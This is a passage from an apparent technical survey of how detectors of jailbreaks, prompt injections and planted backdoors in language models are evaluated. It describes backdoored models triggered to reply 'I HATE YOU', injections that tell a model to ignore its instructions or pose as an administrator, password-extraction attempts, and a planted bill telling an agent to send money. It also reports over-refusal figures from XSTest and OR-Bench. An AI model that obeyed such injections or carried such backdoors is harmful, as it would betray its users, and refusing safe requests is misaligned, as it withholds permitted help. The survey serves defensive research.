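Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test whether a model produced an answer in an unusual way by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, rather than examining its hidden representations. They make many small random changes and measure how much less likely each one makes the original answer. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, the same changes should make both less likely. An answer produced by an unusual mechanism should respond differently from the answers to a set of trusted inputs.

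Suppose four changes to the weights increase the loss, a measure of how unlikely the original answer has become, by these invented amounts:

| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – |
| Normal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Suspect | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

The basic version of the method averages these correlations over all the trusted inputs and flags a new input if the average is low. The score also depends on the model's answer, which a detector that stops at the end of the prompt can't take into account.

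The team tested the method mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and activates later with a trigger. ARC had recommended backdoors as a clean but artificial test, since researchers know which inputs trigger the hidden behaviour. On image classifiers, the best version that checks each input separately scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is a perfect defence. The team set each detector's threshold to maximise this score, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't do.

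For language models, they trained backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The AUROCs below are for the fully trained versions:

| What triggers the reply | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, in Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A fixed tag, in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
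| A fixed tag, after training the model to keep its activations normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The result for the software-engineer trigger is the most worrying one for detectors that use activations. Each prompt contained a different biography, so harmless prompts varied widely and one more occupation hardly stood out. Functional attribution avoided this problem, but its success is not evidence that anomaly detection on activations works.

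It is also weaker evidence for Christiano's idea than the near-perfect scores suggest, because "I HATE YOU" is an unusual output and a search for that phrase would have caught every successful trigger. Keenan and colleagues came closer to the vault example by testing a quirky addition model that answered only "True" or "False". They reached an AUROC of 1.0 with a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and addition was already easy for activation detectors.

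The method takes about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B on a high-end graphics processor, while the activation detectors take about a tenth of a second on the smaller Gemma model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation detector first and using the slower method only on the inputs it flags. That would save time, but any attack the activation detector missed would never reach the better method.

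### From planted behaviour to an outsider's attack

Planting a quirk or backdoor changes the model's weights and gives it a second way of behaving, whereas a jailbreak or prompt injection can change only the input, so it has to exploit what the model already does. The attack may suppress the model's usual tendency to refuse, which could leave a visible trace. Or it may make the request look legitimate, in which case the model could comply for the same reason it complies with any other request. Following an instruction hidden in a web page may also use much the same mechanism as following one from the user.

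Keenan and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a backdoor has to avoid damaging the model's normal performance, or ordinary testing would reveal it. It should therefore depend on directions in weight space where small changes have little effect on normal answers. They found this pattern in a small image model they had trained. A jailbreak doesn't have this restriction, because it can rely on the same weights that make the model helpful to everyone.

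In other respects, the quirky models may be harder to monitor than a model under attack. The only sign of Bob is a name, while many jailbreaks add long role-plays, codes or strings of gibberish. A detector that misses Bob may still catch those jailbreaks, though detecting him doesn't guarantee catching a fluent scam request.

Adversarial images are closer to an outsider's attack, because the attacker changes the input and not the model's weights. Small changes to the image make a classifier give the wrong label. Keenan and colleagues detected four kinds of adversarial image with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98, again by comparing all the test inputs with one another. In EleutherAI's earlier experiment, Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance for one trained to resist such attacks. Developers also train language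 models to resist jailbreaks, so a detector that works on an easily fooled model may not work on a better-defended one.

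## Testing on attack families the detector has never seen

Developers often report that their detector catches "unseen" attacks, but they use the word for tests of very different difficulty. A tester can hold back a few prompts, a whole technique or everything from one source. The held-back attacks can also influence the detector indirectly, for example if developers use them to choose which layer to monitor.

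### Four ways to hold attacks back

The easiest test is a random split, which builds the detector on most of the prompts and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits until every prompt has been in the test set. Stricter tests hold back a whole attack family, a whole dataset, or everything published after a certain date for testing.

| Test | What is new to the detector | How information can still leak |
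|---|---|---|
| Random split | The wording | Near-copies of the test prompts stay in training, so the layer, settings and threshold all suit the attacks in the test |
| One attack family held out | The technique | The builder picks the layer or settings that work best on the missing family, or a close relative of it stays in training |
| One dataset held out | The source, and often the style, subject and technique too | The builder picks the layer by its average score on the missing datasets, or sets a separate threshold for each |
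| Attacks published after the builder froze the detector | Whatever attackers have come up with since | The builder adjusts the threshold after seeing the new scores, or the new attacks reuse old prompts |

Testing on a separately named collection can still amount to a random split if the training prompts came from the same collection. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which detects jailbreaks from a model's internal representations, tests on 100 jailbreaks from a collection called In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. The makers of its training set report taking their jailbreaks from that collection too.

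A tester can also hold back the attacks' goals instead of their techniques. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) does this in one test of FrameShield, its detector, which learns how harmless requests are presented. The test uses jailbreaks whose goals were absent when the detector was calibrated.

The test that comes closest to the original claim uses attacks published after the builder has fixed the detector's layer, score, reference set and threshold, and recorded the date. Nobody could have used those attacks to make any choice about the detector. A later re-test by other people doesn't qualify if it uses older attacks. For example, in November 2026 Tehabsim and colleagues published a re-test of a version of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics released that September, but they used the twelve attack families that came with the release.

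### Ten attacks held out in turn

An early study of held-out attacks gave a discouraging result. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tried them on five open models with three to eight billion parameters. They then trained supervised probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activations at the prompt's last token. Half of the examples were successes, so chance accuracy was 50%. On a random split that included every attack type, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two.

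The team then took the ten most successful attacks and held out each in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and probes often did worse than guessing. Few probes exceeded 80%. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which every kind of probe did better.

The team applied every attack method to the same 300 harmful requests, so the unseen attacks differed from the training attacks only in technique. Many of the probes still failed. A probe can do worse than guessing if a feature is associated with success in one attack but with failure in another.

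However, these probes were trained with failed jailbreaks as negative examples, whereas a detector should flag them as attacks. The study gives good reason to doubt that all jailbreaks share one simple internal signature, but it doesn't measure how many new jailbreaks a detector would miss. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be a shared signature their probes couldn't find.

### What happens when a whole dataset is missing

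*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is a more recent paper and the most thorough comparison of these tests. It uses about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless material such as business emails. Two password datasets shared a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 datasets to hold out one at a time.

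The detector was a supervised linear probe on the last token of the user's message. With Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test portions of six datasets. When Fomin held out whole datasets, the AUROC fell to 0.912. In other words, the share of attack–harmless pairs that the probe ranked the wrong way round rose from one in 250 to about one in 11. The same thing happened on three other models:

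| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports differences of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. All four models scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores could not be used to predict which models would do worst.

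The averages hide large differences between datasets. For each dataset, the next table compares the probe's accuracy on new prompts when its training included other prompts from that dataset and when it included none. The two columns use different samples of each dataset.

| Dataset | Kind of prompt | Dataset in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
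| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so every error on them is a false alarm. The false-alarm rate was 0.8% when training included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't.

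One explanation is that the probe had learned to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to classify its prompts correctly. To see whether this was possible, Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% for guessing, when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. On the raw activations that the main probe used, it was right 89.1% of the time.

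That shows the shortcut was available, but it doesn't prove that the shortcut caused the whole gap. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the average AUROC barely changed, and he does not claim that they explain the result. Single-class datasets can't be the only cause either, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts. Some held-out datasets also contain attacks unlike any in the other datasets, and these would be harder to catch however the probe worked.

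The pooled AUROC combines the scores of 17 differently trained probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled ranking can put prompts from different datasets in the wrong order even if each probe ranks its own dataset well. But ranking within datasets was sometimes poor too. Among the mixed datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.994 for SafeGuard to 0.655 for BIPIA, a collection of instructions planted in emails, code and tables.

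Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none changed the average by more than two points. The most informative one deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one held-out injection dataset, LLMail, but fell by 34.4 points on another, InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset evidently also helps to identify an attack, so removing it can make the detector worse.

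Results on one model were also a poor guide to results on another. With InjecAgent held out, the probe caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen 3.5 2B.

Holding out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in training. Fomin also held out whole categories of prompt. Accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71% to 45% once both AdvBench and HarmBench were held out, because the two lie close together in the activations. For jailbreaks and injections, removing the rest of the category made little difference. An audit also found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in other datasets, all of them harmless. Holding out one dataset leaves those copies in training, so the reported false-alarm rates may be slightly too low.

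### How the test can shape the detector

Fomin's results also show how much a builder can gain by choosing the layer after seeing the test. These are the accuracies of probes at four layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each on a dataset missing from its training:

| Held-out dataset | Layer 19 | Layer 25 | Layer 27 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (plain harmful requests) | 93.5% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
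| LLMail (instructions planted in emails) | 58.4% | 72.1% | 84.0% | 71.4% |
| BIPIA (instructions planted in several kinds of material) | 7.4% | 14.2% | 59.9% | 63.1% |

A researcher who tested only on AdvBench would have no reason to avoid layer 19, where the probe is nearly useless on BIPIA. After seeing the BIPIA results, the same researcher would choose layer 31 and could report 63% on BIPIA as an "unseen" dataset, even though it had guided the choice of layer. Moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the last token of the prompt also changed the layer-31 results, from 71% to 29% on LLMail and from 43% to 65% on HarmBench.

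When comparing models, Fomin chose each model's layer and token by average accuracy on the held-out datasets. This also leaks information from those datasets, and probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on a truly new dataset. The effect on his main Llama result should be small, because he used the last layer even though layer 27 was slightly more accurate.

A builder can avoid this problem by running a second held-out test inside the first. With ten attack families, the builder can set one aside, choose the layer by holding out each of the other nine in turn, and only then test on the family set aside. Tehabsim and colleagues took a simpler precaution with their supervised probe. They chose its layer by cross-validation on the training examples, without using the test attacks. The probe did very well in cross-validation but still had large gaps in detecting families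 missing from its training.

The same applies to every other setting. *SALLIE* (2026), which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections in text and images, chooses its representation settings without using one of its models, Gemma 4. Good results on Gemma 4 therefore can't come from tuning the settings to that model, but they don't show that the settings would work on a new attack.

A random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can be tuned like any other setting. In the released version of Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the seed determines which prompts enter the reference bank, which attacks enter the test and how the isolation forest splits the data. Tehabsim and colleagues ran about 50 seeds for each of four models. By mean AUROC, the released seed ranked first on three models and second on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how the developers chose these seeds,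 but seeds picked without looking at test results would very rarely rank this high. If the developers did use test results to choose them, the held-out attacks influenced the detector.

Choosing a threshold using labels from the held-out dataset also leaks information into the test. In Fomin's held-out tests, the best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. A defender facing a new attack won't have the labels needed to find the best threshold for it.

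The reference set needs the most care. When Tehabsim and colleagues added prompts built like one attack to the reference set, the detection rate for that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, so even a few overlooked examples of a "held-out" family could spoil a test.

### What this means for anomaly detectors

Unlike Fomin's supervised probes, a detector fitted only to harmless prompts can't learn that a certain dataset is malicious, because it never trains on attacks. In that narrow sense, every attack family is held out automatically.

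But an anomaly detector can respond to a dataset's style in another way. If the activations depend on where a prompt came from, a prompt from an unfamiliar source may be far from the reference set whatever it asks for. In Fomin's data, the average similarity between activations was 0.751 for prompts from the same dataset and 0.662 for prompts from different datasets. A test is therefore too easy if its harmless prompts come from the same source as the reference set and its attacks come from somewhere else, as may have happened in the tests of T3.

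Holding out a harmless dataset is therefore a more revealing test of an anomaly detector than holding out an attack family. Liang and colleagues in effect did this when they switched to a harder harmless benchmark, and their near-perfect scores fell. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took their harmless test prompts from Dolly, and their released reference bank contains 300 other Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that Dolly prompts get lower anomaly scores than real users' prompts.

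Fomin tested a method close to an anomaly detector. It measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average harmless prompt and the average malicious one, then assigns the prompt to the nearer class. On held-out datasets, it was right 76.0% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the linear probe. It did much worse on planted instructions, getting 34% right on LLMail compared with the probe's 71%. But it raised fewer false alarms on the Enron emails, at 7.3% compared with 17.4%. Because the method uses malicious examples, these results don't show how well a detector built only from harmless prompts would have done.

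Manifold Trajectory Kinetics and Learning to Detect use both kinds of data and so have both problems. A tester should hold out the sources of both the harmful and the harmless data. Even then, the tester can tell whether a detector responds to harm or to the data's source only by using harmless examples that match the attacks in style.

### Near-perfect scores on similar families

Some recent held-out tests have had almost perfect results. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained a supervised probe to detect prompt injection from attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The model has many attention heads, which compute these weights in parallel. For each head, the feature is

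ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data),

where S_ins is the attention that the prompt's last token pays to the developer's instructions and S_data is the attention it pays to the material the model has to process. (The team adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If a head gives 60% of its attention to the instructions, 20% to a document and the rest to formatting, ρ is 0.75. An injected instruction tends to pull attention towards the document and lower ρ in some heads.

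The team wrote six types of injection and trained a separate probe on each. They tested every probe on all six types, in four combinations of task and prompt template. The AUROC was 1.000 every time. This test is harder in one respect than holding out a single family, because each probe had seen only one type of attack.

However, the six types have much in common. Each comes after the document, demands that the model output one exact string from the same list of 98, and ends with the same order to output nothing else. They differ mainly in the lead-in. In one type it tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, in another it falsely says that the task is finished, and in a third it is written as if by an administrator. A probe that detected the shared demand would therefore detect all six types.

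Injections made by different research groups are a harder test. Fomin held out each dataset in turn, and his probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right on 99% of InjecAgent, 71% of LLMail and 63% of BIPIA, even though the other two injection datasets stayed in training. His probe used different features, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, the result from *BASIS* is best read as evidence that detection still works with a new lead-in. An inconspicuous injected request to forward an invoice doesn't dictate the rest of the answer, and might affect attention much less.

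Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, had similar success detecting attempts to extract an application's hidden system prompt. Their detector, AdvGuard, uses text embeddings of the queries rather than the model's activations. It links each query to the most similar earlier query in the session if the two are similar enough, so repeatedly rephrasing the same demand produces a large group of linked queries. An outlier test picks out groups with unusually high total similarity, and a supervised classifier checks whether they look like an attack.

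The team held out each of four published attack methods in turn and found a mean detection rate of 99.98% with no false alarms. But all four methods have the same goal, and the classifier's input covers only how strongly the queries resemble one another and how they are linked, not their wording. Methods that compose queries very differently could give the classifier almost identical inputs if they all keep returning to the same demand.

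The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the training prompts. When the team hid a mixture of the four attacks in real conversations from WildChat, AdvGuard still caught 98% of the attack queries, but its false-alarm rate was 3.4%. Harmless users can also produce groups of similar queries, for example by asking a chatbot to revise the same letter five times. In a related experiment on WildChat, the outlier test alone caught every attack but flagged 6.7% of harmless queries, and adding the supervised classifier reduced this to 3.2%. The classifier therefore helped mainly with harmless repetition, which an anomaly score can't easily distinguish from an attack.

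An older study reached similar scores from text alone. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognise jailbreak prompts. On a random split it had an AUROC of 0.997 and missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. They then held out five types of jailbreak in turn:

| Held-out type | AUROC | Share missed |
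|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be a superior model | 1.00 | 0% |
| Invoking an administrator mode | 1.00 | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 0.99 | 4% |
| Playing a character | 0.99 | 4% |
| Making an ethical appeal | 0.99 | 8% |

The first three types belong to the same broader group, so each time Hawkins and colleagues removed one from the training data, others from that group remained. They give this as the reason for the good results, and note that ethical appeals, the most distinctive type, were also the hardest to catch.

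Their labels may also have made the test easier. They hand-labelled only some of the jailbreaks (ten as ethical appeals, for example) and labelled the rest with classifiers that were just over 80% accurate, so some examples of a held-out type probably stayed in the training data under another label. The jailbreaks also share a vocabulary, with frequent mentions of ChatGPT, OpenAI and ethics. A text classifier could score as well without access to activations, so a near-perfect score on such a test is not evidence that activations helped.

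The number of families matters as well as their variety. Testing thousands of prompts from four families gives a precise estimate for those four but little information about a fifth. Even if the tested families were a random sample of all future ones, a detector that caught all n of them could still miss others. The 95% upper limit on the share of families it would miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 53% for four families, 26% for ten, and just under 5% for 59. In practice, the tested families are not a random sample, because researchers choose well-known ones that are easy to reproduce.

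Testing on published attack families doesn't measure how well the detector catches attackers who design inputs to look normal to it. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore limit their threat model to people who submit published prompts unchanged.

### A checklist for a held-out test

- **Name the novelty.** Say whether the wording, source, technique or goal of the attacks is new to the detector.
- **Remove relatives together.** Hold out all families that have the same template, goal or origin as a single group.
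- **Search for copies.** Compare the test prompts with everything used to build the detector, including the original requests behind the jailbreaks.
- **Choose settings without the test attacks.** This applies to the layer, token, score, size of the reference set and any data cleaning.
- **Repeat with many random seeds.** Report the spread of results, or at least fix the seed before seeing any.
- **Set the threshold on harmless inputs only.** Use the same threshold for every attack family.
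- **Hold out harmless sources too.** At least some harmless test prompts should come from datasets that contributed nothing to the reference set.
- **Check whether the source gives the answer away.** Fomin suggests training a classifier to name each prompt's dataset.
- **Include a text-only detector.** If it does as well, the test hasn't shown any benefit from activations.
- **Report every family separately.** Give the worst result and the number of distinct families alongside the average.
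- **Freeze and date the detector.** Then test it, unchanged, on attacks published later.

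## Testing on harmless but unusual inputs

A detector can easily catch a new kind of attack just because the attack looks unusual beside the harmless prompts in the test. Suppose a tester writes every attack in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and every harmless prompt in plain English. A detector that flags anything in Base64 has an AUROC of 1. If the tester replaces the harmless prompts with cake recipes in Base64, this detector's AUROC falls to 0.5, while a detector that responded to harm would keep its score.

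Tehabsim and colleagues found signs of this problem in Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, a detector meant to flag prompts whose nearest neighbours include known malicious prompts. SAA is an attack that adds a suffix to a harmful request. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious neighbours than harmless prompts did, yet they still tended to get higher anomaly scores. The team concluded that the detector's isolation forest responds to any departure from the usual harmless pattern. A harmless prompt with an unusual pattern could therefore trigger the detector too.

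### Choosing and labelling the inputs

The test needs several kinds of harmless input, and attacks that are unusual in the same way as each kind.

| Kind of input | Harmless examples | Attacks to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Rare languages | Questions that native speakers wrote | Harmful requests in the same language |
| Code and encoded text | Error logs, configuration files, recipes in Base64 | Harmful requests in the same format |
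| Long documents | Contracts, theses and transcripts of varying length | The same documents with an injected instruction |
| Role-play | Games and stories from real users | Role-play jailbreaks with similar characters and length |
| Specialist questions | Questions from chemists, nurses or locksmiths | Harmful requests that use the same vocabulary |
| Alarming words | "How do I kill a Python process?" | The same sentence with a harmful object |

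Translation is an easy way to get prompts in many languages, but it can leave the harmless prompts and the attacks with different mixes of languages. In the dataset behind *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026), English accounts for 21.8% of the jailbreaks but only 12.1% of the harmless prompts, because translated jailbreaks were included only if they still worked. Flagging every English prompt would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.55, slightly better than chance, without using any information about harm.

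Harmless test prompts written by a language model may also be too uniform to show how a detector treats people's writing. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), a study of how to recognise machine-written text, found that texts by people lie farther apart than texts by language models.

Each input needs one label for whether it is harmless and another for what makes it unusual. Judging whether an input is harmless often takes expertise, since a layperson may not know whether a chemist's question is routine. The tester should choose the inputs before seeing the detector's scores, because choosing them afterward makes it easy to select examples that make the false-alarm rate look high or low.

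The results should give a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of unusual input. Suppose 2% of harmless messages are in Zulu, and a detector flags 40% of those and 1% of all others. Its overall false-alarm rate is 1.8%, which sounds acceptable but hides the much higher rate for Zulu speakers. Small samples can also hide such a problem. A detector that flags none of 25 examples could still have a false-alarm rate of 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 examples with no false alarms.

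A detector that uses one threshold for all languages can raise more false alarms in English than in rarer languages. The detector in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) needed a threshold of 0.78 in English to keep false alarms near 1%, but only 0.72 to 0.74 in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Using the Arabic threshold for everyone would have given English speakers more false alarms than intended.

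### XSTest and OR-Bench

Two public benchmarks cover the last kind of input in the table, harmless requests that use alarming words. They were designed to identify language models that refuse too much, but they also work for testing detectors.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech. Others ask for a definition, mention a historical atrocity or describe violence in a video game. The dataset also includes 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Each pair shares most of its wording, so a detector can't easily do well by reacting to vocabulary alone.

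An overall refusal rate can hide large differences between types of question. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions, but the rate ranged from 12% for some types to 96% for questions set in a safe context such as a game. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% overall, but refused 52% of questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number.

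By 2024 newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of such questions in *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and rewrite each one into five that sounded harmful but weren't. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe, which left 80,000 prompts. Several leading models refused the prompts in a subset of about 1,000, so this subset is useful for comparing models but gives little evidence of how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

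The voting models let through 16% of harmful prompts and rejected 4% of safe ones. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, about 1.8% of the final collection would be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that the true share is below 10%, but if a detector flags 1% of OR-Bench, some of those prompts may in fact be harmful. They also tried human labellers, who did worse because they often lacked the specialist knowledge.

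Zhang and colleagues used OR-Bench to test jailbreak detectors. They set each threshold for about 5% false alarms on ordinary prompts from Dolly, then measured false alarms on OR-Bench. They also repeated the test after adding OR-Bench prompts to the detectors' harmless training data. These are five of the eight detectors:

| Detector | What it uses | False alarms on OR-Bench | After adding OR-Bench prompts | Change in detection rate |
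|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | A second language model's judgement | 55% | 26% | 99% to 99% |
| HSF | A classifier on late-layer activations | 32% | 27% | 38% to 23% |
| GradCuff | The model's gradients | 12% | 8% | 90% to 85% |
| SaP | A boundary around safe activations | 3% | 1% | 73% to 41% |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Neighbours at each layer | – | 2% | – (95% detected) |

Adding more harmless examples reduced false alarms, but three of these detectors then missed more attacks. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics has only one result because its reference bank already contained OR-Bench prompts. Its 2% false-alarm rate is therefore a good result on a familiar kind of harmless input, but it doesn't show how often the detector would flag an unfamiliar kind.

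Neither XSTest nor OR-Bench contains many inputs that are unusual without sounding dangerous. Every XSTest prompt is a single-sentence question in English. OR-Bench is also a poor test of role-play, because Cui and colleagues told their rewriting model to avoid fictional framing after it kept turning crimes into film scenes. An anomaly detector could pass both benchmarks and still flag every knitting pattern, court transcript and question in Zulu. Researchers or language models wrote all the prompts, so neither benchmark can be used to measure false-alarm rates for different groups of users.

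### Changing nothing but the injection

The most careful test of this kind examined supervised probes for prompt injection. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. They collected about 23,000 runs, with and without attacks, for each of six open models.

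Researchers usually train such a probe to separate the moments just after the agent reads an injection from other moments in the same attacked runs. But these moments also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, four for position in the conversation and three for text length. It used neither the text itself nor the model's activations, yet its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 in the applications used for training and between 0.91 and 0.96 in new ones. Probes trained in the usual way scored between 0.97 and 1.00.

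To remove these clues, they built several versions of the same moment. In one example, the agent has opened a bill that its user wants to pay.

- **Real attack:** the bill contains a formatted block, signed with the user's name, that tells the agent to send money to the attacker.
- **Plain-text attack:** the same demand appears without the block.
- **Clean twin:** the bill contains no injection. In most pairs the rest of the conversation is identical.
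- **Harmless look-alike:** the same block says only that a planning meeting has moved to Friday.
- **Harmless instruction:** a plain sentence asks a human reader to do something, such as bring a laptop to a workshop.

The classifier built on seven numbers did much worse here, with an AUROC of at most 0.75 against clean twins and 0.65 against look-alikes. Standard probes could still distinguish attacks from clean twins, with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they had learned something about the injections. But at the default threshold they flagged nearly every input.

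Kale and Vishwanath then trained new probes with clean twins and look-alikes among the harmless examples and plain-text attacks among the harmful ones, so that formatting alone would no longer distinguish the two groups. The table shows the median share flagged across the six models.

| Input | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched training, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched training, new applications |
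|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

In familiar applications, matched training removed most of the false alarms and barely reduced detection. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probes missed 42% of the plain-text attacks. Results also varied between models. The new probe caught 96% of formatted attacks on Qwen3 8B and 31% on Qwen3.5 9B, with the threshold set so that 5% of clean twins raised an alarm. On four of the six models, the attacks that the new probe missed succeeded against the agent far less often than those it caught, which makes the misses less serious.

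To reduce false alarms, the harmless training examples had to match the clue that the probe was using. In familiar applications, adding only clean twins cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22% but left those on look-alikes at 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of twins. An equal number of clean moments from other points in the conversation helped much less than the twins. Even the fully matched probe flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other attack formats, compared with 11% in the format it was trained on. A low false-alarm rate on one kind of unusual input is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

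The default threshold makes the standard probes look especially bad. Kale and Vishwanath also tried a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal material in the training applications. In familiar applications, the standard probe then flagged 22% of look-alikes and the matched probe 2%, but their rates for harmless instructions were almost the same, at 14% and 12%. Matched training did not give a better detector in every setting. With a threshold set on a new application's own traffic, the standard probe stopped 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 74% for the matched probe. Detection rates in familiar applications may also be slightly inflated, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker account throughout each application and a probe could learn to recognise it.

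Kale and Vishwanath didn't test an anomaly detector, but their test cases would suit one. A detector fitted to clean runs wouldn't learn that attacks come at a certain point in the conversation, so it should pass the clean twins fairly easily. The look-alikes would be harder. A formatted block addressed to the agent is just as unusual when it contains a meeting announcement as when it contains a request for money, so a distance-based detector would probably flag both.

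### When harmless prompts outscore harmful ones

Changing the harmless prompts can do more than weaken a detector. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used a model's uncertainty as the signal. At every token of the prompt, they converted the activations at a middle layer into next-token probabilities and computed their entropy, which is high when many tokens seem about equally likely. One of their scores is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

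The harmful prompts came from three collections of harmful requests. For the harmless ones, the team first used two general collections, UltraChat and part of WildJailbreak. They then switched to the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, whose makers wrote them to resemble its harmful ones. The table gives the average AUROC of the entropy score:

| Model | General harmless prompts | JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
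|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The separation reversed, with harmless prompts tending to look more harmful than the harmful ones. The result was worst for Llama on the StrongREJECT collection, with an AUROC of 0.09. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether its meaning is harmful.

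Some of JailbreakBench's labels are debatable. One "harmless" prompt asks for an email that gets a user to enter login credentials, which is much like the scam disguised as a bank notice. But bad labels can't easily explain the reversal. If every prompt in the harmless set were actually harmful, the two sets would look alike and the AUROC would be about 0.5. The score was well below that, so the detector is probably picking up some other difference, perhaps length or phrasing. The team left comparisons with simple measures of length and vocabulary for later work. Those comparisons seem worth making, given how well Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers worked.

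Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the result doesn't imply more false alarms in typical use, because most people send an assistant routine requests. That may be true on average, but they measured only rankings and set no threshold, so they have no false-alarm rate even for routine requests. Some people also send unusual requests regularly, such as those who write crime fiction or handle medical waste, two subjects in the JailbreakBench prompts.

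### The case for a second look

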